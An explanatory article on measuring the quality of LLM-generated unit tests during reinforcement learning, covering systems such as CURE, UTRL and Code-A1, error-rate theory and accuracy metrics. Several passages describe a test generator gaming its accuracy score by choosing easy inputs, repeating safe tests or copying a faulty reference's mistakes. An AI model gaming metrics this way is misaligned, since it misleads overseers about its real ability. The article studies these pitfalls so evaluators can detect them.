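# Measuring the quality of generated tests while the test generator is still being trained

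## Generated tests as a training signal

A unit test is a small piece of code that runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected result. Programmers write unit tests to catch mistakes, and developers of language models also use them to teach models to write programs. The model writes a program and earns a reward if the program passes the tests. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own output instead of copying worked examples.

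The method needs good tests for every task, but these are scarce. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that even carefully built benchmarks usually have only three to five tests per problem, few enough that a faulty program can pass by luck. Several research groups have therefore trained language models to write tests, often while another model, or the same one, learns to write programs. The model that writes tests is the *test generator* and the one that writes programs is the *code generator*, even when a single model does both. Generated tests can supply rewards, and researchers also use them to monitor training. But the test generator changes at every training step, so the tests used for measurement change too.

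### One task, three tests

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes several tests that its trained model wrote. One of the tasks they test is to find the most frequent values in a list of positive integers and return how many elements of the list have one of those values. For the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 1, 4, the answer is 4, because 1 and 2 both occur twice and no value occurs more often.

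Here are three possible tests for it. The weak one is the trained model's own; the other two are made up for illustration.

- **Wrong:** input 5 5 6 6 7, expected result 2. The answer should be 4. A model that misread the task as asking for the highest frequency would write this test.
- **Weak:** input 1 2 2 3 3 3 4 4 4 4, expected result 4. This is correct, but on this list the highest frequency is 4, and so are the largest value, the most frequent value and the number of distinct values. A program can misunderstand the task in any of those ways and still print 4.
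- **Sharp:** input 7 7 8 8 9 9, expected result 6. The highest frequency is 2, the largest value is 9 and there are three distinct values, so none of those misreadings gives 6.

Wang and colleagues illustrate their CURE system with the same three cases and add that writing a sharp test is much easier than solving the whole problem. That seems right here, because anyone can count six numbers by hand.

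The part of a test that states the expected result is the *assertion*. (Software-testing papers often use "oracle" for whatever decides if behaviour is acceptable. *GAssert* (2021) defines a perfect assertion oracle as one that passes all correct executions and fails all incorrect ones, which is far more than a test on a single input can do.) One can check the first assertion above by running a *reference solution*, a program that people have accepted as correct for the task. The solution returns 4 on that input, but the test expects 2, so the assertion is wrong. *Reference tests* are tests that come with the task and that people have accepted as correct, such as the worked example with the answer 4.

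Running every candidate program on every test gives a table of passes and fails called the *execution matrix*. Here it is for one correct program and three wrong ones.

| Program | Wrong test | Weak test | Sharp test | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | fail | pass | pass | 2 |
| Returns the highest frequency | pass | pass | fail | 2 |
| Returns the number of distinct values | fail | pass | fail | 1 |
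| Counts every element whose value repeats | fail | fail | pass | 1 |

The correct program ties with a wrong one because the wrong test contains the same misreading as that program and gives it a point. Without that test, the correct program leads by two passes to one. In the bottom row, a program that counts every repeated element returns 6 on the sharp test and passes, but returns 9 on the weak test and fails, so how sharp a test is depends on which mistakes the programs make.

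### The training loop

For each task in a batch, the code generator samples several programs and the test generator samples several tests. The training system runs the programs on the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm, and records each pass or fail in the matrix. A fixed rule then turns these results into a reward for each program, each test or both. An optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs with higher rewards more likely, and the loop repeats with the slightly changed model. CURE samples sixteen programs and sixteen tests per task at each step, and trains its 7- and 14-billion-parameter models for 350 steps.

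The usual optimiser is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025, *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*). A generated test is therefore reinforced only if its reward is above the group's average. If every test for a task earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from the rewards on that task, however good or bad the tests are.

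### Four systems and what they still trust

CURE trains one model to write both programs and tests. It uses reference tests to sort the programs into correct and wrong, then uses the sorted programs to compute each generated test's reward with a formula that weighs the test's accuracy against its error rates.

UTRL, a system by Lee and colleagues, trains two models in turn. The test generator earns reward when the code generator's programs fail its tests, and the code generator then earns reward when its programs pass them. In both phases, a test counts only if a reference solution passes it.

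ATGen (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains only the test generator, which reads a faulty program and tries to write a test that the program fails. A reference solution checks the test's expected output, and human-written tests confirm that the program is faulty. The replacement programs come from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that is not trained during the run.

Code-A1 trains separate code and test models with opposing rewards, and the test model can read the program it is trying to break. The system checks the tests against a reference solution. If a test's expected output is wrong, the system replaces it with the reference solution's output and keeps the test.

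UTRL and Code-A1 use generated tests to set the code generator's reward directly. But in CURE's main training, a program's reward depends only on the reference tests it passes. CURE uses the generated tests afterwards to choose among candidate programs or, in a separate experiment, to train another model.

CURE's abstract describes the training as "without any ground-truth code as supervision". This is accurate but easy to read too much into, and Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in the survey *LLM-Based Test Generation*, use CURE as their example of why a missing reference program does not imply missing reference supervision. The CURE paper calls reference code costly to collect, while Lee and colleagues call reference tests costly and reference code readily available. There is some salesmanship in both claims, since each system does without the material that its designers call costly.

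A reference solution can compute the right answer for any legal input, so it can check a new assertion directly. Reference tests cover a fixed set of inputs, so they can sort programs into those that pass and those that fail, but they can't determine the right answer for 7 7 8 8 9 9. CURE checks a new test indirectly, by running it on programs that passed the reference tests and seeing whether they pass it too. This check is unavailable on a hard task where none of the sixteen programs passes the reference tests.

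Trusted material is not always right either. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) examined the test set of CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest problems, and found that for 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions, some supposedly correct solutions fail the supplied tests. Some of those tests accept only one output where the problem allows several, and others use inputs that the problem statement forbids. CURE trained on 4,500 CodeContests problems. These may not be the same problems, but if their tests have similar faults, some correct programs were labeled "wrong" during training.

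More recent systems differ in whether they rely on a reference solution. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, still begin by training the generator to write tests that agree with a reference solution. *ZeroCoder* (2026) claims to use no reference code or tests, and trains on the pass/fail results of running a model's own programs on its own tests.

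### False passes and false fails

A test, or a whole suite of tests, can misjudge a program in two ways.

| | Test or suite accepts the program | Test or suite rejects the program |
|---|---|---|
| **Program is correct** | right verdict | **false fail** |
| **Program is wrong** | **false pass** | right verdict |

In the small matrix, the wrong test produces a false fail on the correct program and a false pass on the program that returns the highest frequency. The weak test produces two false passes even though its assertion is correct. A false fail means the test is faulty: its expected result is wrong, its input is illegal, or it accepts only one answer when the task allows several. A false pass may only mean that the input didn't trigger the bug, which another test in the suite may still catch. Other tests can't make up for a false fail if a program must pass every test, because one bad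 assertion then rejects every correct program.

Many papers call one of these errors a "false positive", but they disagree about which. In *TOGLL* (2024) and *Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation* (2023), both about models that write assertions for Java programs, a false positive is an assertion that fails on a correct program (a false fail). In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) and *AutoCode* (2025), it is a wrong submission that the tests accept (a false pass). *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) calls a buggy program that passes every test a false *negative*. The usage depends on whether "positive" means a test failure, as in bug finding, or an accepted submission, as in contest judging.

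Papers use "false positive" for two opposite faults, so their rates can't always be compared. The 2023 Java evaluation found a false-positive rate of 47.5% for the assertions of TOGA, an earlier assertion-writing model. There, a false positive is an assertion that fails on correct code. The AlphaCode paper reports a rate of 62% for its dataset before tests were added and problems filtered, and 4% afterwards, but its false positives are incorrect programs that pass the tests. Calling the first fault a "false fail" and the second a "false pass" avoids the confusion.

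### When a score moves

A researcher cannot tell whether generated tests are getting weaker during training just from the share of the code generator's programs that the tests reject. If that share falls over training steps, the tests may have become weaker, the programs may have improved while the tests stayed as good as before, or both may have changed.

In the small matrix, the sharp test rejects two of the three wrong programs and the weak test rejects one. If the code generator stops making two of its mistakes and the only wrong programs it still writes are those that count every repeated element, the weak test catches all of them and the sharp test catches none. The ranking of the tests reverses even though neither test has changed.

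In UTRL, Lee and colleagues tracked the share of sampled programs that fail at least one valid test, averaged over evaluation tasks. When this score levelled off after about 50 steps, they stopped training the test generator and trained only the code generator against its tests. By the time they resumed training the test generator, the score had dropped from 0.626 to 0.375, although the test generator had not changed. Further training raised the score only to 0.447, but the tests from this later stage were better at choosing among candidate programs. Someone judging the tests by this score alone would have concluded that the test generator had got much worse.

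Part of the drop may come from correct programs, which count in the score's denominator. They should pass every valid test, so the score falls when the code generator solves more tasks. But the UTRL code generator reached only 15.3% accuracy on the evaluation tasks, so newly correct programs could account for roughly 15 of the 25 points at most. The rest presumably comes from wrong programs with subtler bugs, which is how Lee and colleagues interpret the result.

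Rising scores are just as ambiguous. The same problem arises in co-evolutionary computing, where researchers breed competing populations such as simulated predators and prey. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) points out that a population's fitness can rise either because it has improved or because its opponents have regressed. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes one remedy from a study that bred poker strategies. The researchers added some hand-coded strategies to the opponents and never changed them. These strategies were not especially good players, but the remedy only required them to stay the same.

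Measures of generated tests should detect *drift*, a change for better or worse in the test generator's true rates of false passes and false fails. UTRL's score moved by 25 points without any drift in the test generator, and a score can also stay flat while the tests and programs change together. The current code generator doesn't affect the result when a reference solution checks the assertions on a fixed set of tasks, but any count of rejected programs depends on which programs the tests were run on.

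When separate models write the programs and the tests, researchers can freeze one and measure how the other changes, as UTRL did. CURE trains a single model to do both, so each update to how it writes programs also changes the parameters it uses to write tests. To separate the two effects, researchers need a reference that training doesn't change, such as a saved copy of the model or a fixed set of programs.

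## How error rates determine whether tests rank programs correctly

Suppose the test generator stops changing, so its error rates stay the same. Counting passes can then favour correct programs over wrong ones even when most of the tests are wrong. Wang and colleagues proved a short theorem showing how good the tests must be for this to happen, and they used it to design CURE's reward.

### The derivation

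Take one task, one correct program and one wrong program, and run both on m generated tests. The outcome depends on three rates:

- **p_u** is the probability that a generated test is right, in other words its assertion accuracy.
- **p_01** is the probability that the wrong program passes a right test.
- **p_00** is the probability that the wrong program passes a wrong test, for instance because both contain the same misreading.

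The first digit of each subscript shows whether the program is correct (1) or incorrect (0), and the second digit shows the same for the test. The theorem assumes that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one.

Now score each test. It scores +1 if only the correct program passes, −1 if only the wrong program passes, and 0 if both pass or both fail. A score of +1 requires a right test that catches the wrong program, which has probability p_u(1 − p_01). A score of −1 requires a wrong test that the wrong program passes, which has probability (1 − p_u)p_00. The average score per test is therefore

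μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00.

The correct program's lead after m tests is the sum of the m scores. By the law of large numbers, the lead divided by m approaches μ as m grows. The probability that the correct program is ahead therefore approaches 1 if μ is positive and 0 if μ is negative, so adding tests makes the ranking worse when μ is negative.

Solving μ > 0 for accuracy gives p_u > p_00 / (1 − p_01 + p_00). With p_01 at 0.3 and p_00 at 0.1, only slightly more than one test in eight has to be right. The threshold is this low because a wrong test hurts the ranking only if the wrong program happens to agree with it, and there are many ways to be wrong. Before CURE's training, the tests of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were right 35.8% of the time on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. Choosing among sixteen programs with sixteen such tests still raised program accuracy from 66.3%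 to 79.4%.

*CVeDRL* (2026), which trains small models to write tests, derives the stricter condition p_u > 1/(1 + c), where c is the chance that a right test catches the wrong program. This is the same formula with p_00 set to 1, which assumes that wrong programs pass every wrong test. But CVeDRL sets c to about 0.96 by using branch coverage, the share of a program's branches that the tests run. This value is generous because a test can run a faulty branch without exposing the fault.

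The quantity μ is also the probability that a correct program passes a random generated test, minus the probability that a wrong program does. For any pass/fail checker, statisticians call this difference Youden's index, or J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled reinforcement learning with a faulty checker and found that the sign of J determines whether a model learns or unlearns. When they added random errors to the rewards of a model learning to write Python, accuracy rose for positive J and fell for negative J. The type of error also matters. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that in the same experiments, at J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

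### An accurate tester and a sharp one

Two hypothetical test generators, A and B, both have p_00 = 0.1, close to what Wang and colleagues measured for CURE. A's tests are right 95% of the time, but wrong programs pass 90% of the right ones. B's tests are right 70% of the time, but wrong programs pass 30% of the right ones.

For A, μ = 0.95 × 0.10 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.09. For B, μ = 0.70 × 0.70 − 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.46. By this measure B, the less accurate tester, is about five times as useful as A.

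Wang and colleagues also show that if μ is positive, the correct program is ahead after m tests with probability at least 1 − exp(−μ²m/8). CURE uses sixteen tests, and the bound guarantees very little for that number.

| | Tester A | Tester B |
|---|---|---|
| μ | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| CURE's bound, 16 tests | 1.6% | 34.5% |
| CVeDRL's bound, 16 tests | 6.3% | 81.6% |
| Exact probability, 16 tests | 77.0% | 99.9% |
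| Tests needed for a 95% guarantee from CURE's bound | 2,959 | 114 |
| Tests that actually suffice for 95% | 36 | 6 |

The exact values use the same assumptions as the bounds and add up the probabilities of every combination of scores in which the correct program leads. Both bounds come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its average. CVeDRL applies the inequality more tightly and gets 1 − exp(−μ²m/2). Neither bound accounts for how often a test gives both programs the same verdict, which nine in ten of tester A's tests do. With sixteen of A's tests, the wrong program is ahead only about 2% of the time, and the two tie about 21% of the time.

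So the sign of μ is informative, but the bound is a poor guide to how many tests to generate. The bound also exaggerates the gap between testers. It implies that A needs 26 times as many tests as B, when the true ratio is six.

A correct program usually has to be ranked against more than one wrong program. CVeDRL adds up the failure probabilities over all the wrong programs, so the number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of wrong programs. But if the number of tests is fixed, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024) proved in *B4* that the chance of the correct program ranking first falls towards zero as the number of wrong programs grows, because eventually one of them passes enough tests by chance to outrank it.

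### Requiring every test to pass

Many training systems reward a program only if it passes all its tests. If ten independent tests are each right 90% of the time, a correct program passes them all with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the suite rejects it about 65% of the time.

The all-or-nothing rule also reverses the order of the two testers. A suite of sixteen tests from A accepts a correct program 44% of the time and a wrong one 9% of the time, so it filters out most wrong programs but also rejects more than half of the correct ones. Sixteen tests from B accept a correct program only 0.3% of the time. They would almost never accept a wrong program either, but a code generator trained on their results would get almost no reward. The all-or-nothing rule is more sensitive to wrong tests than counting passes is, and less sensitive to weak ones, so which tester is better depends on how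 the system will combine the results.

### When an input has no single right output

A correct program passes every right test only if each input has exactly one right output. If the frequency task from earlier asked for any one of the most frequent values, both 1 and 2 would be acceptable for the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 1, 4. A test that expects 1 would then accept some correct programs and reject others. Illegal inputs cause a similar problem because the task doesn't define what a correct program should do with them. Some correct programs may also pass a wrong test on such an input by accident. In both cases the formula in terms of p_u no longer holds, but one can still subtract a wrong program's pass rate from a correct program's.

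Tasks with yes/no answers still have a single right output, but p_00 is much larger because a wrong test expects the only other answer, so any program that errs on that input passes it. Wang and colleagues list these tasks, along with ambiguous tasks and inaccurate tests, as cases where ranking can break down. If wrong programs err equally often on the inputs of right and wrong tests, p_00 equals 1 − p_01, and the formula reduces to μ = (2p_u − 1)(1 − p_01). μ is then positive only if more than half of the tests are right, however rarely wrong programs pass the right tests.

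### When errors go together

CURE's proof treats the m scores as independent. This is reasonable for one task and a fixed pair of programs if the test generator samples each test separately from the same prompt, without access to the programs or its earlier tests. In ATGen and Code-A1, the test generator takes the program as input, so the argument would need reworking. Using error rates averaged over many tasks and programs is a problem because the theorem applies to each pair separately, with its own μ.

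Suppose tester B has its usual rates on nine tasks out of ten. The tenth is easy to misread, and the test generator and code generator tend to misread it in the same way. On that task, p_u is 0.2, p_01 is 0.3 and p_00 is 0.8, so μ is −0.50. The average μ over all ten tasks is still 0.36, but on the tenth task each new test tends to put the wrong program further ahead. However many tests are generated, the ranking is right on at most nine tasks in ten.

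Something similar may explain an odd result from Chen and colleagues. They measured the rates for CodeGen, an older code-writing model, on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python tasks, and found roughly p_u = 0.3, p_01 = 0.4 and p_00 = 0.1, which gives μ = 0.11. If every task had these rates and errors were independent, 100 tests would put a correct program first on most tasks. But on the tasks where only some of CodeGen's programs were correct, picking the program that passed the most tests succeeded 28.6% of the time, compared with 32.5% for picking at random. For most of the other models they tried, counting passes beat random choice. The rates varied greatly between tasks, with p_00 near zero on most of them and p_01 spread about evenly between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that wrong programs with similar bugs will tend to pass the same tests, and that shared misreadings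 can raise p_00.

Averages can also mislead about human-written tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) finds that repairing the tests of 18 of 250 training tasks would remove about half of the false passes, and calls averages "the wrong resolution" for checking rewards.

Shared errors are an old problem in software engineering. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calculates the probability that a bug occurs and escapes detection as the average rate of bugs times the average rate at which tests miss them, plus the covariance of the two rates. If the code generator errs on 20% of tasks and the test generator misses the bug on 20%, then 4% of tasks end with an undetected bug if the errors are independent, and 20% if they occur on exactly the same tasks. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that a separate test-writing agent reduces this overlap only if it doesn't inherit the first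 agent's misreading of the task, and that two agents built on the same model may share mistakes even when neither sees the other's work. That is a concern for CURE, which uses one model to write both the code and the tests.

*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) reports that a faulty program passes tests more often if the model saw the program while writing them. Models seemed less misled by their own faulty code than by faulty code from elsewhere. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) finds that tests written after faulty code repeat its faults and catch fewer of them than independently written tests. A test can also share a program's error when the model hasn't seen the program. *CoSPlay* (2026) gives a real case of a wrong test that, like the one in the small matrix, favours a wrong program over a correct one.

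Tests can also duplicate each other. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) applies a correction from survey statistics, in which n tests with average correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent tests. At a correlation of 0.2, sixteen tests are equivalent to four independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above five. Diversity can matter more than the quality of any one test. In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025), single tests from the 8-billion-parameter CodeRM-8B were worse at judging programs than single tests from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but 100 of CodeRM's tests together were better than 100 of Llama's. The paper gives greater variety among CodeRM's tests as a possible explanation.

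Blind spots do the most damage under the all-or-nothing rule. Suppose nine in ten wrong programs pass each test with probability 0.2, and the rest have a bug that no test triggers. On average, a wrong program passes a test 28% of the time. If the test results were independent, about three in a million wrong programs would pass ten tests, but with these blind spots one in ten will.

### Rates that belong to a pair of models

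A test generator's p_u depends on the tasks and on the tests it writes. But p_01 and p_00 are averages over the code generator's wrong programs, so they depend on both models. For this reason, *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues for measuring false passes on the code generator's own errors rather than on synthetic errors or another model's.

These errors probably become harder to catch as code generators improve, though the clearest evidence comes from language models that judge answers by reading them, rather than from unit tests. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired fifteen such judges with fifteen generators and found that weak generators make more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, which judges easily spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which the share of wrong answers that a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the generator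 got stronger. However, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that programs from stronger models are less likely to fail in the same places, which might make a wrong program less likely to agree with a wrong test.

Rad and colleagues note that a checker's error rates in their model may drift as the checker and the code generator evolve together, so the sign of J gives only the direction of learning at a given moment.

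## Checking assertions against reference solutions

Assertion accuracy is the simplest rate in CURE's theorem to measure because it requires only the generated tests and a reference solution for each task, and no wrong programs.

### The procedure

The evaluator extracts the input and the expected output from the model's answer, runs the reference solution on the input, and compares the result with the expected output. CURE prompts the model to reason first and then write the test under fixed labels for the input and the output. Code-A1 prompts the model for Python assertions that contain a function call and its expected output, and a parser separates the two.

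The comparison also needs rules for differences in formatting. Programs in CURE read and print plain text, so Wang and colleagues converted tasks that pass lists to functions so that the list [1, 2, 3] becomes the line "1 2 3". If a model writes the brackets anyway, a strict text comparison will mark a right answer wrong. The same can happen when one output is 0.5 and the other is 0.50.

A generated test can fail this check because the evaluator can't parse it, because the reference solution crashes or runs out of time on the input, or because the outputs differ. Only a difference in outputs is strictly a wrong assertion. A crash usually points to an illegal input.

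### What to divide by

Suppose an evaluator requests 100 tests. Of these, 90 parse, 80 run on the reference solution without an error, and 60 have the right expected output. Twenty of the 80 repeat an earlier test, and 18 of those repeats have the right expected output.

| What the evaluator counts | Right | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests requested | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Tests that parse | 60 | 90 | 67% |
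| Tests that run | 60 | 80 | 75% |
| Distinct tests that run | 42 | 60 | 70% |
| All tests requested, with repeats as failures | 42 | 100 | 42% |

Every row describes the same 100 answers. Code-A1's validity score resembles the last row, because a test counts only if it runs, is new and predicts the right answer.

The choice of measure matters during training because the measures can change independently. If a model only learns to format its answers properly, accuracy over all requests rises while accuracy over parsable tests stays about the same. If it learns to repeat one safe test, accuracy over all requests rises while the number of distinct correct tests falls. Liang and colleagues recommend reporting how many tests a system attempted, executed, accepted and kept, so that readers can see how many the filters removed.

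Published rates often refer to different stages, such as compiling and passing. *Agent-Based Test Assertion Generation via Diverse Perspective Aggregation* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76.78% of its system's assertions compile and 60.09% pass on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects. If both are shares of the same assertions, about 78% of those that compile also pass, so the same results could be reported as a pass rate of 60% or 78%.

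An evaluator can also score whole suites, counting a suite as right only if every test in it is right. If ten tasks have ten tests each and 90 of the 100 tests are right, per-test accuracy is 90%, but the number of correct suites can range from zero, when each suite contains one wrong test, to nine, when all ten wrong tests belong to one task. Per-test accuracy therefore can't show how many tasks would give correct programs no reward under the all-or-nothing rule.

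### A Pass@k that is really an average

UnLeakedTestBench is a benchmark of 3,909 Python functions from public code, all with fairly complicated branching. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*, call its accuracy measure Pass@k. In research on code generation, pass@k normally means the chance that at least one of k programs is correct, so it can't fall as k grows. Huang and colleagues instead divide the number of correct tests by the number requested:

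Pass@k = (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N) / (N × k),

where N is the number of functions and C_i is the number of correct tests among the k written for function i. If three of five tests for a function are right, the usual pass@5 counts the function as a success, while this one gives it 0.6.

Twelve open models with up to 33 billion parameters averaged 12.69% with one test per function and 12.57% with five. Under the usual definition, five independent attempts that each had a 12.69% chance would give about 49%. (The paper's abstract gives an average accuracy of 41.32% on the same benchmark, which doesn't match its results table.)

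On TestEval, an older benchmark of contest-style functions, the average fell from 57.74% with one test to 51.93% with five. The models write tests one at a time and must make each different from the earlier ones, so they may use up the easy inputs first.

A test counts as correct only if it compiles, runs to the end and agrees with the function, so the low scores can reflect several kinds of failure. The scores also depend on the evaluation setup. Wang and colleagues, who built Code-A1, got a pass@5 of 28.73% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a tenth of the benchmark with their own sampling settings, while Huang and colleagues got 14.05% for the same model. Comparing two checkpoints therefore requires the same functions, prompt and sampling settings for both.

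Memorization may also raise accuracy. The twelve models averaged 48.42% with one test on a larger companion benchmark, which adds functions whose tests were found in public code. The models could have seen those tests in training, though functions with public tests may also be easier to test.

### CURE's results

Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy of CURE's generated tests on five benchmarks, before and after training.

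| Benchmark | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 26.5% | 54.8% | 27.8% | 73.3% |
| MBPP | 35.8% | 79.4% | 72.8% | 91.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.6% | 57.7% | 35.7% | 81.4% |
| CodeContests | 26.7% | 62.6% | 43.8% | 86.0% |
| CodeForces | 18.9% | 45.6% | 20.7% | 82.3% |

The accuracy gains on CodeContests are large, at 35.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 42.2 points for the 14-billion one, each with a standard error of 1.6 points over sixteen evaluation runs. The 200 CodeContests evaluation tasks come from the same collection as the training tasks, but accuracy also rose on the other four benchmarks.

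Some of the 7B model's 35.9-point gain could come from better formatting. Before training, 9% of its tests didn't follow the required format, even after Wang and colleagues had adjusted the prompt to reduce such errors. If this rate holds for CodeContests and unreadable tests counted as wrong, perfect formatting would have added nine points if every unreadable test contained a correct assertion, or about 2.6 if those tests were only as accurate as the readable ones. Even the higher figure leaves about 27 points unexplained. Formatting can explain very little of the 14B model's gain, because its format error rate was only 1%.

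The accuracies are per test. If each of the 14B model's sixteen tests for a CodeContests problem had an independent 86.0% chance of being right, all sixteen would be right for about 9% of problems. The real share is probably higher, because wrong tests tend to be concentrated in hard problems, but it could still be far below 86%.

According to the paper's appendix, Wang and colleagues used reference solutions to decide which tests were right. CodeContests and MBPP come with these solutions. For the other three benchmarks, they generated solutions with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team. They took up to three samples per task and accepted a program as the reference if it passed all the supplied tests.

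This is a reasonable but weaker substitute. A program can pass every supplied test and still be wrong on a new input, in which case a correct generated test for that input is marked wrong. QwQ-32B also comes from the same developer as the models that CURE trains. If they misread a task in the same way and the supplied tests don't catch it, a wrong test will match the wrong reference and count as correct. If none of the three samples passes, the task has no reference and is presumably dropped, which would leave easier tasks in the average. The standard errors don't reflect any of these problems, because all sixteen runs use the same references.

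### Easy inputs

A model can raise its accuracy by choosing easier inputs. For example, a model that works out the right output for 90% of short inputs and 30% of long ones has an accuracy of 60% if half its inputs are short. If it stops writing long inputs, its accuracy rises to 90%, although it has become no better at working out answers.

CURE's prompt encourages some of this by telling the model to start from an input it can reliably handle and to redesign the input if it is unsure of the output. The prompt also asks for a test that separates correct code from incorrect code. This is sensible advice, since a test is useless if nobody can work out its expected output. It also helps explain how the trained 14B model writes correct tests 82.3% of the time on CodeForces even though it solves only 12.1% of the problems.

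One of that model's published tests has the correct expected output but doesn't check the main point of the task. The task describes a row of devices with battery levels. A program goes through them in order, and each device with charge left counts as tested and drains every later device by one. For the levels 1 0 2 0 3, the generated test's expected output is 3, but a program that ignores the draining and just counts the devices with charge also returns 3. The worked example in the task, 1 1 2 1 3, would have caught that program, because the program returns 5 and the correct answer is 3.

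An evaluator can test whether a model has become better at working out outputs by giving the earlier and later versions the same inputs and asking for the expected results. If the later version scores higher when each version is tested on its own inputs, but no higher on the shared ones, the inputs the model generates have become easier. Rewarding accuracy alone encourages a model to generate easier inputs.

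Scores on one kind of task don't carry over to another. When Wang and colleagues ran CURE's trained 14B model on their portion of UnLeakedTestBench, its accuracy was 32.18%, compared with 86.0% on CodeContests. The functions and the format both differ, since CURE trained on programs that read and print text, while UnLeakedTestBench uses function calls.

### When the system repairs the tests

Once Code-A1 has corrected the wrong expected outputs, every assertion agrees with the reference solution. Accuracy measured after this correction is therefore 100%, no matter how many outputs the model predicted correctly. UTRL discards the wrong tests instead, so accuracy on the remaining tests is also 100%.

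The evaluator has to record the model's own prediction before the system corrects or discards it. Code-A1's published code counts each mismatch as an invalid test, and that count lowers the test generator's reward. But repeated tests and calls that crash also add to the count, so a rise could mean worse predictions or more repetition. A separate counter for wrong outputs would tell the two apart.

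Repairing a test generator's outputs during training can hide a decline in its ability to write complete tests. Wang and colleagues trained a variant of their 1.5-billion-parameter system in which the test generator wrote only the inputs and the reference solution supplied all the outputs. When asked for complete tests, this test generator had a pass@5 of 11.18% on UnLeakedTestBench, compared with 27.05% for the full system and 16.29% for the model before training. The decline is unsurprising, since the training didn't require the model to write outputs, but it was barely visible in the scores of the code generator trained alongside it, which averaged 56.59 on three coding benchmarks, against 56.95 for the full system.

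### Errors in the reference

A faulty reference makes some right tests look wrong and can make some wrong tests look right. Let a be the true accuracy, e the share of inputs on which the reference is wrong, and s the chance that a wrong test expects the same wrong output as the faulty reference. If the reference is equally likely to be wrong on the inputs of right and wrong tests, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)es.

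If e is 5% and s is 10%, measured accuracy rises from about 29% to 86% when true accuracy rises from 30% to 90%. A fixed set of slightly faulty references can therefore still be used to detect a change of that size.

A perfect test generator would score 95%, and could score higher only by copying the reference solution's mistakes or avoiding the inputs that trigger them. If the same reference solution also supplies the training reward, training encourages both, so the evaluator should keep separate reference solutions for measurement.

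The danger is greatest when the test generator can read the reference. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, studied four language models on code from 24 Java repositories, both correct and with planted faults. They found that the models' assertions mostly follow what the code does, even where that differs from what it should do.

In UnLeakedTestBench, the function that the model reads is also the reference. The functions come from public code, and Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o look for and fix bugs in the functions they couldn't otherwise run. If a function still has a bug, a test that expects the buggy output counts as correct, and a test that expects the right output counts as wrong. EvoSuite, a traditional test-writing tool for Java, is the extreme case because it gets its expected results by running the current code. Its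 assertions agree with that code more or less by construction, so they are no evidence that the code is right.

### Several permitted outputs

A reference solution can pass a test that accepts only one of several permitted outputs, as long as the solution returns that output. Liang and colleagues give the example of sorting records with equal keys when the order of ties isn't specified.

The Code-A1 paper contains a real example of tests that can reject correct programs, though it doesn't present it as one. The task is to find all distinct triplets in a list that add up to a target, and the statement doesn't specify the order of the triplets. The reference solution sorts the list first, so its triplets come out in sorted order. Both the human-written and the generated tests compare the whole answer exactly, so a program that returns the right triplets in another order would fail.

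When a problem accepts a list in any order and the reference solution returns it sorted, checking against the reference marks a test right if it expects the sorted order and wrong if it expects another. Both tests are faulty because they reject correct programs that use a different order. A fairer test would sort the expected and actual outputs before comparing them.

Ambiguous tasks cause a similar problem, because a test may follow a different sensible reading of the statement than the reference does. Illegal inputs can also go undetected. The frequency task from earlier specifies positive integers, but a typical solution will also count negative ones, so a test with the input −1 −1 2 would match the reference and count as right. The evaluator has to check separately that each input obeys the task's limits.

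### Tests that reject correct programs

Human-written tests for well-known benchmarks contain these mistakes too. SWE-bench gives a model a real issue from an open-source project and judges its change to the code by running tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset meant to exclude impossible tasks. In 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 27.6% of this subset, covering problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

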